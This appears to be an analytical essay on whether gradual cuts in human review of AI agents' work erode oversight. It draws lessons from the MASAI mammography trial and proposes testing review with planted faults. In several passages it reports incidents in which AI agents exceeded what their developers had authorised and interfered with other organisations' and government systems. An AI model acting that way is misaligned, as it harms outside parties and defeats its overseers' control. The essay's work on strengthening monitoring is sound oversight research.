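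These small percentages don't measure how much review the companies have cut, because most of the transcripts are presumably harmless and nobody ever read all of them. They also exclude ordinary checks of whether the agents' code works. A more informative figure is that people review about one in every 2,000 transcripts that the monitors flag. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so whether this is enough depends on how well those systems choose the 50 that people review.

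The human reviewers also have little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to review them all. They could probably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

According to the same paper, companies have given AI less control over decisions than over coding or review. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but people still supervise the work it leads and approve the results. Senior staff make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. If companies reduce human involvement in stages, human approval of these decisions may be among the last things they remove.

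### What companies compare a cut with

The software company's target counted every merged pull request the same, whether an engineer had spent an hour on it or nobody had read it. The company could therefore meet its target without comparing its new level of review with any earlier one. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

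When Anthropic replaced users' approvals with a classifier in Claude Code, it compared the two. But the paid testers in the comparison had let most of the planted commands through, so the classifier could easily do better than they did and still do worse than a careful reviewer.

A more rigorous example comes from Sweden's breast-cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted the AI group's examinations by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two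 read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists read the examinations.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20% relative to the rate with double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results.

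| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI. The ratio of interval cancers with AI to those without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

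The trial is strong evidence that an organisation can sometimes reduce human checking substantially without letting more errors through. The third row is equivalent to a catch share, with cancers in place of an AI's faults, and it was higher in the group with less human reading. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the third row overstates the benefit. A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial can't show what would happen without one.

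### What a later trial should be compared with

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) concludes that health services may consider adopting AI-supported reading. If they do, it will become current practice, and someone may then propose that no radiologist should read the low-risk examinations. Researchers would have to decide whether to compare this proposal with AI-supported reading or with the original double reading.

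The better choice depends on how good AI-supported reading really is. The table shows the highest rate of interval cancers, relative to double reading, that the next trial would allow if it also used a 20% margin.

| Next trial compares the proposal with | If AI-supported reading's true ratio is 0.88 | If it is 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| Double reading | 1.20 | 1.20 |

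If the first trial's estimate is right, a pairwise comparison is stricter, because it prevents the health service from losing most of its improvement. If the trial's favourable result was due to chance and AI-supported reading is really 18% worse, the same comparison could accept a rate 42% above the original. The safest rule is to require the proposal to pass both comparisons, with double reading as the fixed baseline.

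The most direct way to do this is a trial that compares three groups under the same conditions. But doctors who believe the first result may consider it unethical to assign women to double reading without AI.

Researchers could instead compare the proposal only with AI-supported reading and combine the result with the one from MASAI, but the combined result would include the uncertainty from both trials. If the second trial were as precise as the first, the proposal would need an estimated 21% fewer interval cancers than double reading to rule out a 20% increase. With a direct comparison of the same precision, an estimate of 11% fewer would be enough. Dropping the direct comparison with double reading therefore makes the requirement much harder to meet, even after only one step.

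A cheaper design applies several reading methods to the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both methods were non-inferior to double reading, and the trial compared each with it directly, even though AI alone removes more human work than one radiologist with AI. These results cover only cancers found at screening, so they can't replace a count of interval cancers.

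A fixed baseline could also weaken if radiologists lose practice. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. That was a single before-and-after study, so something else may explain the drop. But if radiologists lost skill in the same way, a double-reading group in 2030 might miss more cancers than the one in MASAI did, and the new proposal would look better than it should. Researchers should also check the new group's results against the original 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, allowing for changes in the women who attend.

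### When companies have gone back

The case for reducing review in small steps depends on being able to reverse a mistake, and in 2026 some AI companies pulled back. In July, OpenAI withdrew an internal model designed for long tasks, then restored limited access with added monitoring. This shows that a company can reduce an agent's freedom after expanding it, without having to return to exactly the earlier arrangement.

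Larger pauses followed a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised and interfered with other organisations' computer systems. Pistillo and colleagues write that the incidents involved all the leading developers and that each began in a company's internal use of AI.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused more of its training. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it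 was confident it had additional safeguards.

The August and September pauses followed visible failures, and none was a response to a measured decline in how many faults reviewers caught. The reason for the July withdrawal is less clear.

Those who judge each step against current practice expect a company to notice and correct its mistakes, and these companies did act once something had plainly gone wrong. Those who want a fixed baseline worry more about losses that never produce an obvious failure. If escaped faults rose from 10 a month to 62 over ten steps, there might never be a day bad enough to make anyone stop, and the pauses don't show that a company would respond to such a gradual rise.

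Some successful corrections may also never have been made public. A company that restored a check because its monthly figures had worsened would have little reason to announce it, whereas an attack on another organisation is hard to keep quiet. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that companies ignore gradual decline.

Even a visible failure can take time to stop. In the September incident, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's automated monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

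A pause in training stops the agents for a while, but it doesn't restore human review of work that people had stopped reading. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Unless the company had also added many reviewers, each reviewer still had far more agent activity to cover than anyone could read.

### The missing series of catch shares

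To find out whether small cuts in human review have added up to a large loss, someone would have to measure the share of faults reviewers catch before the first cut and after each cut, using comparable faults. Nobody has published such measurements for the human reviewers at the leading AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run, or at least published, even one test of the people who review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

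The companies have let outsiders test the monitors. Apollo Research planted failures in records of agents' work to see what the automated reviewers in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex missed. Pistillo and colleagues propose extending this test to the whole review process by planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

Regulators in other fields already require similar tests. In the United States, airport security staff see fake weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, which is another reason planted faults can make review look better than it is.

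One round of testing would usefully show regulators how well review works now, but not how much it had worsened. To show that, a company would also have to publish the date of each cut, what it compared the new arrangement with, and the results from the same kinds of planted faults before and after the cut. Anthropic's test of testers against its classifier comes close to this for a single step.

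Companies that have already cut their review can no longer test their 2024 process by planting faults, but they can get part of the answer from their records. When a serious fault is found, engineers can often trace it to the change that introduced it and check whether a person reviewed that change. Suppose people skip 32% of changes, and 60% of the serious faults found later come from those. Such faults would then be about three times as common among skipped changes as among reviewed ones. This could mean that human review was stopping many faults, or that the skipped changes were riskier to begin with. To distinguish between these explanations, the company could have engineers review a random sample of the changes it now skips.
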